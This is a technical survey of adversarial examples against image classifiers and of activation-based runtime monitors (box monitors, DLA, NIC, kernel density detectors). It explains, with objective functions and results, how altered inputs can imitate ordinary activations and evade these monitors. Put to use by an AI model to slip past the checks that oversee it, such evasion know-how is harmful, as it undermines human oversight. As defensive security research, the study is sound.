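Geng and colleagues' loosest patterns overlapped between digits, but after they tightened the patterns slightly, a solver proved that no input could follow two digits' patterns at once. The tighter patterns also fitted fewer ordinary images. For the digit 0, the number fell from 967 of the 980 test images to 775. An altered 1 could still follow the pattern for 8 alone.

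Retraining the later layers, as Cheng, Wu and colleagues do for empty corners, cannot resolve a collision either, because any change to them that lowers the network's confidence on x′ lowers it equally on z. The earlier layers would have to change, or the monitor would have to read something other than that layer. In the two-input network, a check on the raw inputs would flag v = 0.05 because v was always zero in training, but it would also flag every harmless change in v.

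### Collisions in trained networks

Collisions are easy to find in the two-input network because both neurons depend on the same sum, s. Increasing v by 0.05 and decreasing u by 0.5 leaves s unchanged. Larger layers can also have directions in which the input can change without affecting the layer. If a layer has 100 neurons and the image has 784 pixels, the weighted sums of all 100 neurons stay constant along at least 684 independent directions. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, call collisions of this kind trivial for continuous inputs. They also note that a collision in one layer carries through all later layers, so monitoring those layers too would not help.

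In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) altered an image of a 3 to make one image that looked like a 6 and another that looked like a 4. All three images produced identical values in the 100-neuron first layer of a digit classifier. The activations in every later layer, the prediction and the output of any activation monitor must therefore be identical too.

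In wider layers, fewer images can share the same activation vector. A neuron that is on fixes one weighted sum of the pixels exactly, while a neuron that is off only sets an upper limit on its sum. Once the neurons that are on fix as many independent sums as there are pixels, only one image can produce the vector. Behrmann and colleagues trained a second digit classifier with 3,500 neurons in its first layer, so that roughly 784 would be on at a time. Among test images with 723 to 784 neurons on, some had only a bounded set of images with the same vector. In initial experiments on these bounded sets, any possible change to the image was imperceptible, and so too small to turn a 3 into a 6. But monitors usually read narrow layers near the output, and a wide first layer doesn't stop a later layer from giving different images the same vector.

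Collisions must exist in a narrow layer because it has fewer possible activation vectors than there are possible inputs. A digital image with 784 pixels of 8 bits each can take 2⁶²⁷² forms, but 40 neurons stored as 32-bit numbers can take at most 2¹²⁸⁰, so many images must share a vector. We can't tell from this count which images collide. They could be two images of random noise or two slightly different copies of the same 3, and neither pair would help an attacker. Benedetti and colleagues also distinguish whether collisions exist from how hard they are to find. For layers with random weights, binary inputs and a specially designed oscillating activation function, they prove that algorithms that fix the input values one after another almost never find two very different inputs that collide. They don't prove this for ReLU layers or for other kinds of algorithm.

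An attacker needs an altered image x′ that lies within the budget around a correctly classified image x and has the same activation vector as some image z of another class. The image z can be far from x′. In the two-input network, (0.25, 0.05) is 0.05 away from (0.2, 0) but 0.5 away from (0.75, 0), the input whose activation vector it shares.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes the same input as a change from x and as a change from z. The network is too sensitive to the change from x, which is small and preserves the true class but still alters the prediction. It is also too invariant to the change from z, which alters the true class but not the prediction. The two-input network has both faults, because the weight of 10 on v makes it sensitive and adding u and v discards the information that would distinguish the classes.

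Their experiments demonstrated this invariance on real images, using networks that lose no information before the final step, when the classifier keeps one score per class and ignores the remaining values. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored values from another to produce images that looked like the second but had exactly the scores of the first. This worked on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where all 1,000 class scores stayed the same. A monitor of those scores could not distinguish the images, but one that also read the ignored values could, because this kind of network never gives two different images the same full set of values.

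The researchers didn't require these changes to be small, so the results don't establish that a faintly altered image can produce exactly the same activations as an image of another class. Reducing a network's sensitivity to small changes may also make the invariance worse. Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction, even when those changes stayed within a norm limit.

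So a real network may have no exact collision within a small budget of a given image. A monitor with any tolerance can fail even without an exact collision, because x′ only has to come close enough to the recorded vectors of the wrong class. Attacks that imitate another image's activations are designed to bring x′ this close. Tightening the abstraction helps as long as x′ is farther from those vectors than ordinary new images of that class are. If x′ is as close as those images, a monitor that relies on distance can't flag it without also flagging many correct answers.

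## Whether adversarial inputs leave abnormal activations

Researchers who use a network's activations to detect attacks assume that an input that fools the network also disturbs its hidden layers recognizably. If so, an activation monitor could catch attacks even though it was designed for something else. Experiments since 2016 have produced strong evidence for and against this assumption, and the results depend largely on the attacker's goal.

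### Detectors that find attacks in the activations

Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) proposed in *DLA* (Dense-Layer-Analysis) that adversarial inputs produce a distinctive pattern in a network's dense layers, where every neuron receives values from every neuron of the previous layer. To build their detector, they attacked their own network with a known method, recorded the values of all dense layers on the original and altered images, and trained a second network, the alarm model, to tell the two groups apart.

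They tested FGSM, PGD and three other attacks, including the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that produces a wrong answer. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were justified. A perfect detector scores 1. When they tested each alarm model on the attack it was trained on, the scores ranged from 0.975 to 0.993 on MNIST and from 0.727 to 0.855 on CIFAR-10.

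The CIFAR-10 scores are less impressive than they look. The tests used about as many altered images as originals, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67. On average, the alarm models wrongly flagged 22% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and missed 16% of the altered ones, compared with 2% and 1% on MNIST. They also had trouble with unfamiliar attacks. On CIFAR-10, they averaged only about 0.50 against the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with about 0.80 against the other four.

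The researchers also checked whether the alarm models were merely detecting noise. They added as much noise to ordinary images as the attacks had added, and the scores fell by at most 10%. The alarm models had therefore learned something more specific to attacks than the presence of a disturbance.

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that needs no examples of attacks. Ma and colleagues argue that attacks work by giving a layer unusual activation values or by changing which neurons in one layer switch on which neurons in the next, a relation they call provenance. A monitor that reads a single layer cannot check provenance.

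For the value channel, they train a one-class support vector machine for each layer, which learns a boundary around ordinary examples. The provenance channel is harder to model because a single layer can have 802,816 neurons, so they attach a small classifier to each layer that predicts the class from that layer alone. They then record which pairs of predictions occur in consecutive layers on ordinary images. In their example, a change from bat to bird between consecutive layers can be normal, but a change from dog to bird is suspicious. A final model combines the results from all the layers.

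The tests covered 11 attacks and 13 networks, with 100 altered images for each attack on each network. On MNIST, the detector caught every image from the gradient-based attacks and raised false alarms on 2.5% to 3.8% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, it caught more than 90% of the altered images from every attack, with about 4% false alarms. On ImageNet, it caught over 90% in most cases, but the false alarm rate rose to between 7.2% and 14.6%.

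Both channels were necessary. On CIFAR-10, the value models alone caught every FGSM image, while the provenance models caught 52%. The provenance models did better against an attack that changes a few pixels strongly, catching 94% in one version of that test while the value models caught 58%.

Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, rely on the same assumption but do not read activations at runtime. They measure the power a microcontroller draws while it runs the last layer of a small network, since unusual activations should change it, and compare the result with ordinary measurements for the predicted class. In 318,400 tests on digits, photographs and speech commands, using FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, the detector missed 40 adversarial inputs and raised no false alarms.

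All the detection rates above come from fixed attacks. Each team also ran a separate test with an attacker who knew about it.

| Detector | Result when the attacker knew about the detector |
|---|---|
| DLA | On MNIST, 99% of attacks succeeded, with changes 62% larger on average. On CIFAR-10, 84.1% succeeded, but the average change grew from 0.14 to 5.06 (L2 norm). |
| NIC | On MNIST, the attacker needed changes 1.4 times as large and 1,200 times as long to find them. |
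| AdvScan | No attack succeeded, but the attacker only varied the strength of existing attacks. |

Sperl and colleagues' detector forced attackers to use larger perturbations, but most attacks still succeeded. On CIFAR-10, however, the perturbations grew 36-fold, so some of the successful attacks may exceed any reasonable limit on perturbation size. Ma and colleagues also make attacks harder by choosing among several randomized versions of their detector at runtime, though they acknowledge that they can't prevent attacks completely.

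The AdvScan test provides less evidence about a capable attacker. Paul and Zuzak began with a strong attack and weakened it until the detector stopped flagging the input, but by then the network was classifying the input correctly again. They did not test an attacker who searches for an altered input whose power trace resembles that of an ordinary member of the wrong class.

### Abnormal compared with which class?

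Paul and Zuzak altered images of 0 so that a small digit classifier classified them as 6, using 100 images for each of the three attacks. They then measured how far the final layer's ten activations were from their average on ordinary 0s. The ordinary 0s formed a compact cluster, and the altered images were clearly separate from it.

However, these ten values are the class scores, so an ordinary 6 would also lie far from the cluster of 0s. A per-class monitor would compare the altered image with ordinary 6s, which this activation measurement did not include. The power measurements are better evidence because they distinguished the altered images from the reference for 6.

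Ma and colleagues' analysis has a similar gap. They argue that if an attack leaves the provenance unchanged, the activation values must differ from those of an ordinary input, since otherwise the network would not make a mistake. The altered image's activations must differ from the original's, but collisions show that they can match those of an ordinary image in the class the network now predicts.

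*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured both distances on ImageNet, using attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class. In the last convolutional layer, many altered images had activations far from those of real images in their original class, and the great majority were closer to those of the target class. The same image can therefore score as very abnormal on a detector that compares it with its true class, but much less abnormal on a per-class monitor.

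### Altered images that imitate another image's activations

An attack can also aim directly for familiar activations. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start with a source image x and choose a guide image g, usually from another class. They look for an altered image x′ that satisfies:

minimize ‖h(x′) − h(g)‖, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ

Here h is the activation vector of a chosen layer and δ is the perturbation budget. The objective doesn't include the predicted class. x′ looks like the source to a person, but its activations should resemble the guide's.

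Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, and its late layer FC7, which has 4,096 neurons. The table gives the average distance between the altered image's activations and the guide's, as a share of the distance between the source's and the guide's.

| Largest change to any color value, out of 255 | Distance remaining at FC7 | Distance remaining at the second convolutional layer |
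|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 79% |
| 10 | 12% | 66% |
| 15 | 7% | 57% |
| 20 | 6% | 50% |
| 25 | 5% | 45% |

The researchers considered the distortion negligible at a budget of 10, which is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that budget, the altered image covered 88% of the distance to the guide at FC7. It was often the guide's nearest neighbor in that layer, and was much closer to the guide than real images of the same class usually are to their nearest neighbors. In 71 of 100 pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbors. In another sample of 100 pairs, the network assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95 and never to the source's class.

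An altered image's activations can be close to those of one ordinary image and still be outliers, so the researchers also modeled the activations of real images near each guide. The altered images fitted these models well, but images from Szegedy and colleagues' earlier attack, which aims only for a wrong class, did not. So in this study, whether an attack left abnormal activations depended on whether it was designed to imitate ordinary ones.

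The effect doesn't seem to depend entirely on training. In an untrained CaffeNet with one kind of random weights, the attack again left only 12% of the distance at FC7 with a budget of 10. With another kind, it left 26%. The researchers suggest that the network's structure may be partly responsible.

On handwritten digits and low-resolution images, the attack worked in some cases, but in others it needed perturbations large enough to leave visible traces of the guide. It also often failed at FC7 in a CaffeNet retrained to recognize photographic styles. Many experiments on activation monitors use MNIST, so the close matches on ImageNet don't establish that an attacker could do equally well against those monitors.

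Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) generalized the idea in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* with a method called layerwise origin-target synthesis. It steers an image toward any chosen activation vector at any chosen layer, so the target need not come from a single real image. They tested it on face recognition systems that store an average activation vector for each person and accept a new image if its vector is close enough to that average. This rule works like a per-class monitor that uses a ball around the average instead of a box.

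The distance limit was set so that the system would wrongly accept only 1 in 1,000 ordinary images of other people. Twelve people each tried to pass as every other person in a set of 2,622 identities. The attack succeeded for all of them, whether the system measured straight-line distance or the angle between vectors. When the network classified the face directly, the attack succeeded in about 98% of cases and usually needed more visible changes. The angle-based system recognized ordinary faces more accurately but was the easiest to fool.

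In these experiments, an attacker could imitate closeness to familiar activations more easily than a network's full decision. But the systems had no separate classifier to fool, and the researchers set no perturbation budget in advance. They measured afterwards how similar the images looked, and the average for adversaries from outside the dataset was at least 0.98, where 1 means identical.

Neither study tested a box or pattern monitor. A strict box monitor requires all 4,096 values to stay within their recorded intervals, which a small overall distance does not guarantee. A small change in a value near zero can also switch a neuron on and alter the activation pattern.

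### Matching one layer is not enough

Ordinary activations are harder to imitate when a monitor reads several layers. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* with their statistical indistinguishability attack. It alters a set of images so that the network assigns each to a chosen wrong class, while the set's activations follow the same distribution as those of ordinary images in the same classes.

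Their main detectors also work on sets of images. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* proposed a statistical test that could detect sets of 50 adversarial inputs with high confidence, but with less confidence as the sets got smaller. Kaya and colleagues applied a similar test to the activations of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Their test detected PGD every time from sets of only 30 images.

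When the attack matched only the layer before the output, with a perturbation budget of 0.03, the detector on that layer caught just 1% of sets of 100 images. Detectors on most earlier layers still caught between 80% and 100%. When the attack matched the fifth layer instead, detection fell to 3% at that layer but remained at 100% at the fourteenth.

The mismatch arises because images that are close in one layer may be far apart in another. The researchers measured the distances between pictures of ships and horses at different layers. The rankings of these distances correlated at 0.77 between the second and fifth layers but at only 0.16 between the second and fourteenth. A picture of a ship altered to be close to a particular horse in one layer may therefore be far from that horse in another.

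This defense failed when the attack's objective included every layer. The network still misclassified 97% of the altered images as the attacker intended, and the detectors at each layer caught between 0% and 3% of sets of 100 images. An altered image could resemble different ordinary images at different layers, rather than the same guide image at all of them.

In the comparison with Sabour and colleagues' attack, the detectors caught more than 60% of sets of 100 images at most of the layers when Kaya and colleagues gave each altered image its own guide. Images that pass individually can therefore still look unusual as a group. But a runtime monitor has to decide on each image as it arrives, so it cannot use this signal before accepting the first image.

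Kaya and colleagues also tested four detectors that judge single images. The table gives the share of ordinary images each detector would have to flag to catch 95% of the altered ones. A detector that guessed at random would have to flag 95% of the ordinary images.

| Detector | What it checks | PGD | Attack on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | whether similar activations are common in the layer before the output | 40% | 95% |
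| I-Defender | how well that layer's activations fit a model of the class | 34% | 92% |
| Odds | how the class scores respond to added noise | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | how close the input is to ordinary ones at several layers | 83% | 90% |

I-Defender is the most similar of the four detectors to a per-class activation monitor. Its false alarm rate would have been too high for most uses even against PGD, and it did little better than guessing against the attack on all layers. The researchers had aimed the attack at the assumption behind all four detectors, that adversarial inputs have unusual activations, without tailoring it to any one of them.

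The attack has limits. A detector that received 2,000 altered images, half of them for tuning, identified the attack in 78% of trials. The attack also needs access to the target network. When the researchers prepared the images on a separately trained network of the same type, only 46% fooled the target, and the detector on the best layer caught 84% of sets of 100 images. The altered images fooled a network trained to resist small perturbations 42% of the time.

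### Typical and necessary abnormality

Two different claims can explain these results:

- **Typical abnormality:** most adversarial inputs that a particular attack produces have activations outside the abstraction.
- **Necessary abnormality:** every adversarial input within the perturbation budget has activations outside the abstraction.

The first claim is often true. Attacks such as PGD are optimized only to change the network's answer, so nothing in their objective favors ordinary activations. The results from DLA, NIC and AdvScan support the first claim for the attacks tested. Even a perfect detection rate would not establish the second claim.

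A single exception refutes the second claim, and the imitation attacks produced many against detectors based on distance or density. The claim can still hold for a particular network, monitor, image and budget, as it did in the two-input network for the box monitor at small budgets, but it has to be established separately for each case.

A monitor that guards against chance disturbances, such as dirt on a lens or a change in lighting, only needs them to produce abnormal activations usually, not always. These disturbances are not chosen to evade the monitor, so a high detection rate can be useful even if there are exceptions. But the rate has to be measured on disturbances the system will actually meet, and detection rates for attacks are a poor substitute. Sperl and colleagues' method could not detect the network's ordinary misclassifications, even after they trained an alarm model on those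 errors.

NIC's tests with simulated dirt, lighting changes and covered patches seem closer to what is needed. NIC detected all of these images, with false alarm rates of 2.5% to 3.4% on MNIST and 13.8% to 15.9% on ImageNet. But the images came from DeepXplore, a testing method that searches for changes that activate rarely used neurons. Ma and colleagues give this as a reason why the images violate NIC's models of normal behavior. Dirt that lands on a lens by chance may cause errors without activating such neurons.

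A monitor that has to stop any attacker within the budget needs every adversarial input that fools the network to leave abnormal activations, not just most of them, because an attack succeeds if the monitor accepts even one. A weaker guarantee may be useful if attackers cannot access the network, since the images that Kaya and colleagues prepared on another network succeeded less often and were easier to detect. But that protection depends on what the attacker knows, and attackers who knew about earlier detectors often evaded them.

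## Experiments that attacked box monitors

The attacks that imitate another image's activations fooled detectors based on distance or density, but nobody had tried them on box monitors. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar attacked box monitors, using Henzinger and colleagues' monitor as a case study. They searched for small changes to an input that reverse the monitor's output, and they checked whether the monitor flags digits altered by standard attacks on the classifier. They then combined the two approaches and reported success on all 300 images they tried.

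### Reversing the monitor's verdict

The attacks on the verdict leave the network's prediction unchanged. To push a valid input out of its box, the attacker starts from an input x⁰ that the monitor accepts and looks for the closest input that it flags:

minimize ‖x − x⁰‖, subject to monitor(x, predict(x)) = flag and predict(x) = predict(x⁰)

The attacker starts with an input that the monitor flags, such as a digit the network never saw in training, and looks for a change that moves it into a box, so that the monitor accepts it. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar measure the size of the change with the L2 norm or the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels.

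Neither problem limits the size of the perturbation in advance. An exact solution would give the smallest change that reverses the monitor's classification, and that change could then be compared with any perturbation budget. An optimizer that finds some input satisfying the constraints gives only an upper bound on the size of that smallest change.

In the two-input network described earlier, which computes s = u + 10v, the input (0.2, 0) belongs to class A, and box A covers values of s from 0.1 to 0.3. Raising v by slightly more than 0.01 takes s past 0.3, so the monitor flags the input although the network still correctly answers A. An attacker who changes only v has to raise it by 0.05, about five times as much, to get a wrong answer accepted. An attack's success at getting valid inputs flagged is therefore weak evidence of how easily wrong answers get accepted.

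Tight boxes make it especially easy to get valid inputs flagged. Each face of a tight box marks the lowest or highest value that a neuron took in training, so at least one training input lies exactly on it. Any change to that input that pushes the neuron's value outward triggers a flag, however small. In the two-input network, (0.3, 0) is a training input that lies on a face.

Cheng's margin guarantees that this cannot happen when no pixel of a training image changes by more than Δ. The guarantee also covers the L1 and L2 norms that Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar use, because a change of at most Δ in either norm cannot alter any pixel by more than Δ. It applies to a new image only if the altered version is within Δ of some training image.

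The same margin also helps an attacker get a wrong answer accepted. If each box in the two-input network gets Cheng's margin for Δ = 0.01, box B begins at s = 0.59 instead of 0.7, because changing both inputs by 0.01 can shift s by 0.11. The smallest budget that gets a wrong answer accepted near (0.2, 0) then falls from about 0.045 to about 0.035. Cheng's version for on/off patterns has a similar trade-off, since it leaves a neuron unspecified if the change might switch it on or off.

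### Searching with general-purpose optimizers

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar tried their attacks on four networks. Two were toy networks, one resembling a circuit for exclusive or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and the other taken from an online teaching tool. The remaining two classified MNIST digits. One had learned two digits, leaving eight unseen, and the other had learned three. For each network, they picked 20 random inputs and counted how often each of four optimizers found a solution.

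Two of the optimizers, COBYLA and SLSQP, search locally around a starting point, and the other two, differential evolution and SHGO, search globally. The local methods failed on the MNIST classifiers. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar attribute this to the images' 784 pixels, because changing many of them moves an image relatively far from the original, which kept the search close to its starting point.

The form of the constraints probably contributed too. The monitor's verdict has only two values, and a tiny change to one pixel usually doesn't alter it, so a local search has no information about which direction leads to a solution. The researchers attribute SHGO's success to its not needing derivatives, but COBYLA doesn't need them either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

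Differential evolution found more solutions than SHGO in some cases, but its images were so noisy that a person would easily notice the attack. The researchers label one of these images an unsuccessful attack, even though the search was for the smallest change. SHGO did best when they considered both the success rate and how well the digit kept its shape. It finished in a few minutes on an ordinary computer, while most of the other optimizers took 10 to 15 hours.

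Twenty inputs per network is a small sample. An attack that fails on 14% of images would still succeed on all of 20 random ones about 5% of the time. Using only two or three known digits may also have made the monitor look weaker than it usually is. When Henzinger and colleagues compared layers on MNIST, the last hidden layer was precise enough on its own if the network was trained on many digits. With few known digits, no single layer detected novelties as well as several layers together. The monitor that Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar describe uses one layer. However, they also show examples from a ten-digit classifier, where SHGO pushed valid digits out of their boxes.

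### Standard attacks on a ten-digit classifier

These searches all hold the prediction fixed, so they don't test whether a monitor accepts adversarial inputs. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar tested this with a classifier trained on all ten digits and a monitor with one box per class and no tolerance. They altered 100 MNIST images with several attacks from a software library, then counted, for each attack, the images whose prediction changed and how many of those the monitor accepted.

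The monitor accepted most of the adversarial inputs. A chart shows the counts for each attack, but the text gives no overall percentage. Because the attacks were fixed, this result is the paper's clearest evidence that the activations behind a wrong answer can stay inside a box without any special search.

The researchers then varied the monitor's settings:

| Change to the monitor | Effect on adversarial inputs | Necessary effect on false alarms |
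|---|---|---|
| Two or three clusters per class instead of one | the monitor flagged more | the same or more |
| Tolerance of 0.1 or 0.25 instead of zero | the monitor accepted more | the same or fewer |

Extra clusters can only shrink the region that a single box accepts, and a tolerance can only enlarge it. The last column follows from this geometry, as does the direction of the effects on adversarial inputs. The experiment showed that the effects were large enough to be visible on real attacks.

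Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar don't report how many false alarms the extra clusters caused, so we can't tell whether three clusters are better than one or just make the monitor stricter. Henzinger and colleagues needed an enlargement factor of 0.09 to avoid false alarms on MNIST. If the two studies measure enlargement the same way, that is close to 0.1, a setting at which more attacks pass.

The monitor in this experiment was also simpler than the one its inventors, Henzinger and colleagues, recommend. They used clustering, and in their main MNIST comparison they monitored four layers. This experiment used one box per class, so its result does not show how many of the altered digits would have passed the stricter version.

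The paper also has no table of perturbation sizes, which can strongly affect the share of attacks a box monitor accepts, as they do in the two-input network. A high acceptance rate on MNIST might therefore come from large perturbations. Smaller perturbations could give a lower rate, though they would also fool the classifier less often. The experiments used only MNIST and toy networks, so they offer no direct evidence about photographs or traffic signs.

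### The reported 100% success rate

Some altered digits fooled the classifier but not the monitor. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar suggest starting another search from these images to find nearby ones that the monitor accepts. They applied SHGO with the L1 norm to FGSM-altered images and reported 100% success over 300 MNIST images. But they had to drop the constraint predict(x) ≠ predict(x⁰), which requires the prediction to differ from the one for the original image.

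Whether the network's answers were still wrong depends on which constraints the researchers kept. The search for an accepted input normally keeps the prediction the same as at its starting point. If that constraint stayed in force and the search started from an FGSM image that the network already misclassified, the final answer was wrong too. This would also explain why the researchers had to drop the other constraint, which requires the prediction to differ from the one at x⁰. If x⁰ is the starting point in both constraints, no image can satisfy them together.

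If the search no longer constrained the prediction, it only had to find an image that the monitor accepts, and it could have done so by undoing the attack. The original digit is close to the FGSM image, and probably the network classifies it correctly and the monitor accepts it. A search that moves back toward the original may therefore soon reach an accepted image that the network classifies correctly.

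The two-input network allows both outcomes. Suppose an attack has changed (0.2, 0) to (0.24, 0.04). The true class is still A, but the network answers B, and the box monitor flags the answer because s = 0.64 lies outside box B. From there, an attacker can get an accepted input in two ways:

| Change to v | New input | s | Network's answer | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.006 | (0.24, 0.046) | 0.70 | B (wrong) | accept |
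| −0.034 | (0.24, 0.006) | 0.30 | A (right) | accept |

The wrong answer is closer, so an exact minimum-change search would find it. A search that stops at some other accepted input could return the right answer, and both results would count as successes in a tally of accepted inputs. On another network, the right answer might be closer.

In *Security of Abstraction Based Novelty Detection in Deep Learning*, a master's thesis supervised by Nassar, Hajj Ibrahim (2021) describes the combined attack as making the classifier output a wrong class and bypassing the monitor at the same time. That was clearly the aim, but the thesis presents the attack as a demonstration that such inputs are feasible. One example is enough to show feasibility, whereas the 100% figure is a rate over 300 images.

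The figure does show that the monitor accepted all 300 final images. That sample is large enough to indicate a very high acceptance rate, since a true rate of 99% would produce 300 acceptances in a row only about 5% of the time. It is less clear how much the search contributed, because the monitor had already accepted most adversarial inputs without it. The researchers' plots from before the search show a mixture of accepted and rejected images. If the 300 included both kinds, SHGO only had to change the monitor's decision on the rejected ones.

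The size of the final change is also uncertain. The search minimizes the distance from the FGSM image, not from the original digit, so the total change can be as large as the FGSM change plus the search's own. To show that the combined attack produces accepted adversarial inputs, the researchers would need to count the final images that are both misclassified and accepted, and measure how far each is from its original.

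### Later tests of box monitors

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments, and Henzinger and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. *On the security of deep learning novelty detection* (2022), the follow-up journal article from the same project, covers the same attacks and repeats the claim that an altered input can both fool the classifier and bypass the monitor. It also investigates auto-encoders, networks trained to reproduce their input, as a possible defense.

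Other researchers have tested box monitors on adversarial inputs without trying to evade the monitor. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) compared a version of the box monitor with two others, ALOOC and ODIN, on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. ALOOC tries to reconstruct the input image and flags it if the reconstruction is poor. ODIN uses the network's confidence in its answer. The table gives the results for images altered by FGSM.

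| Dataset | Monitor | Altered images missed | Unaltered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boxes | 16% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOOC | 29% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 81% | 14% |
| Traffic signs | Boxes | 0% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | ALOOC | 59% | 22% |
| Traffic signs | ODIN | 2% | 92% |

The box monitor missed few altered images, but it also flagged most unaltered ones, so its low miss rate is weak evidence against Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar. It flagged every traffic sign image, altered or not. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 84% of the altered images and 92% of the unaltered ones. It also flagged between 61% and 79% of the familiar images in tests where the unfamiliar images came from new classes instead of attacks.

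Ferreira and colleagues used a variant of Henzinger and colleagues' monitor that reduced the activations of the monitored layer, which had 128 neurons, to two dimensions and drew the boxes there. The original monitor checks every neuron in the layer, so the high false alarm rates may result from this reduction. Ferreira and colleagues did try several reduction methods, numbers of clusters and enlargement factors, and they chose the settings using only ordinary data.

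Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar counted the attacks that a monitor accepted but not its false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues counted both, but their monitor raised too many false alarms to be usable. Because there is a trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, a fair test would first set the monitor to an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 1% or 5%, and then measure how many adversarial inputs it accepts at each perturbation budget.

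Guérin and colleagues came closer to the original design. They built boxes from the last layer before classification in two larger networks. Their tests included the attacks FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for a small change that crosses the boundary between classes. They ran all three with a software library's default settings. The boxes caught 77% of errors on average, but that average also covers new classes and changes such as blurring and altered brightness, so the rate on attacks alone could be much lower.

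Designers of later monitors have mostly studied other questions. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes and compares 19 monitors, including the box monitor. Its case study ranks monitors on noise, higher contrast, inverted colors, rotation and an unfamiliar set of characters. It leaves out the box monitor because the ranking measures performance across all possible thresholds, and a box monitor has no single threshold to vary. The scored version by Yahiaoui and colleagues would have such a threshold.

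## How detectors fare against attackers who know them

A detection rate measured on a fixed attack is the share of that attack's adversarial inputs that the detector flagged. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for other adversarial inputs within the same perturbation budget, and the rate does not measure how often the detector would flag those.

The gap can be as wide as possible even in the two-input network from earlier. Its box monitor accepts the answer A when s = u + 10v lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the answer B when s lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose an attacker runs FGSM on the training inputs with a budget of 0.08, so that both input values change by the full 0.08. The table gives the results for class A, and the results for class B mirror them.

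| Training input | s after a change of 0.08 | Monitor | s after a smaller change | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.98 | flag | 0.76 (change of 0.06) | accept |
| (0.2, 0) | 1.08 | flag | 0.75 (change of 0.05) | accept |
| (0.3, 0) | 1.18 | flag | 0.74 (change of 0.04) | accept |

FGSM fools the network every time, and the monitor flags every result because the attack pushes s out of the far side of box B. But each of these training inputs also has an adversarial input within the same budget that the monitor accepts, and the attacker can reach it by stopping sooner.

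A detector-aware attack looks for a wrong answer and an acceptance together. In general form, it seeks an altered input x′ that solves:

maximize E(x′) − λ·D(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

E measures the classifier's error, D is the detector's alarm score and ε is the budget. The weight λ sets the importance of lowering the alarm score relative to increasing the error. The attack succeeds only if its result meets the three conditions for an accepted adversarial input. A search with badly chosen terms or weights can miss an input that meets all three.

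Some detectors do badly even before the attacker adapts. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compared a new detector with 15 existing ones on four ImageNet-scale networks, using attacks aimed only at the classifier. Several strong detectors did hardly better than guessing on at least one network, and they failed on different networks.

### Ten detectors in 2017, thirteen defenses in 2020

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detectors from seven papers. They considered three attackers: one who is unaware of the detector, one who knows its type and training method but cannot see the trained detector, and one who knows everything about it. The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. Five detectors made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data.

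Three of the ten detectors read hidden activations. The first, by Metzen and colleagues, attaches a second network to an inner layer of the classifier. It caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. When the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack was used without trying to evade the detector, the best version the researchers could train caught 81% of the altered images and raised false alarms on 28% of ordinary ones. An attacker who knew about the detector defeated it completely on CIFAR-10. This required changing the images 34% more on average, but they still looked the same as the originals.

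Another detector summarizes the activations of several layers and accepts an image only if it passes a test at each one. Its inventors reported that the first test caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, the first test caught 62% with 37% false alarms. The complete detector wrongly flagged 92% of ordinary digits.

The third, kernel density estimation, is the most similar to a per-class activation monitor. It compares an image's activation vector in the last hidden layer with those of the training images in the predicted class, and flags the image if too few are close. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against attacks that didn't try to evade it, scoring the altered image as more typical than the original in 80% of cases. On MNIST it worked against attackers unaware of it. Attackers who knew about it could evade it, but the average change to the image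 rose from 2.05 to 3.81 in the L2 norm, a size at which people begin to notice that something is wrong. An attack based on a separate 5% of the training data, without the detector's full record, succeeded with changes of the same size.

One detector runs the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and measures how much the answers vary. It caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to fool the network and detector together. After they redesigned the attack's objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it needed changes about five times as large as before, though these were still imperceptible. Of the ten detectors, this detector was the only one they did not consider completely broken.

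By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defense tested it against attackers who knew about it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected thirteen defenses from leading conferences, several of them detectors, and circumvented them all. They contacted the teams that had proposed the defenses, and twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results.

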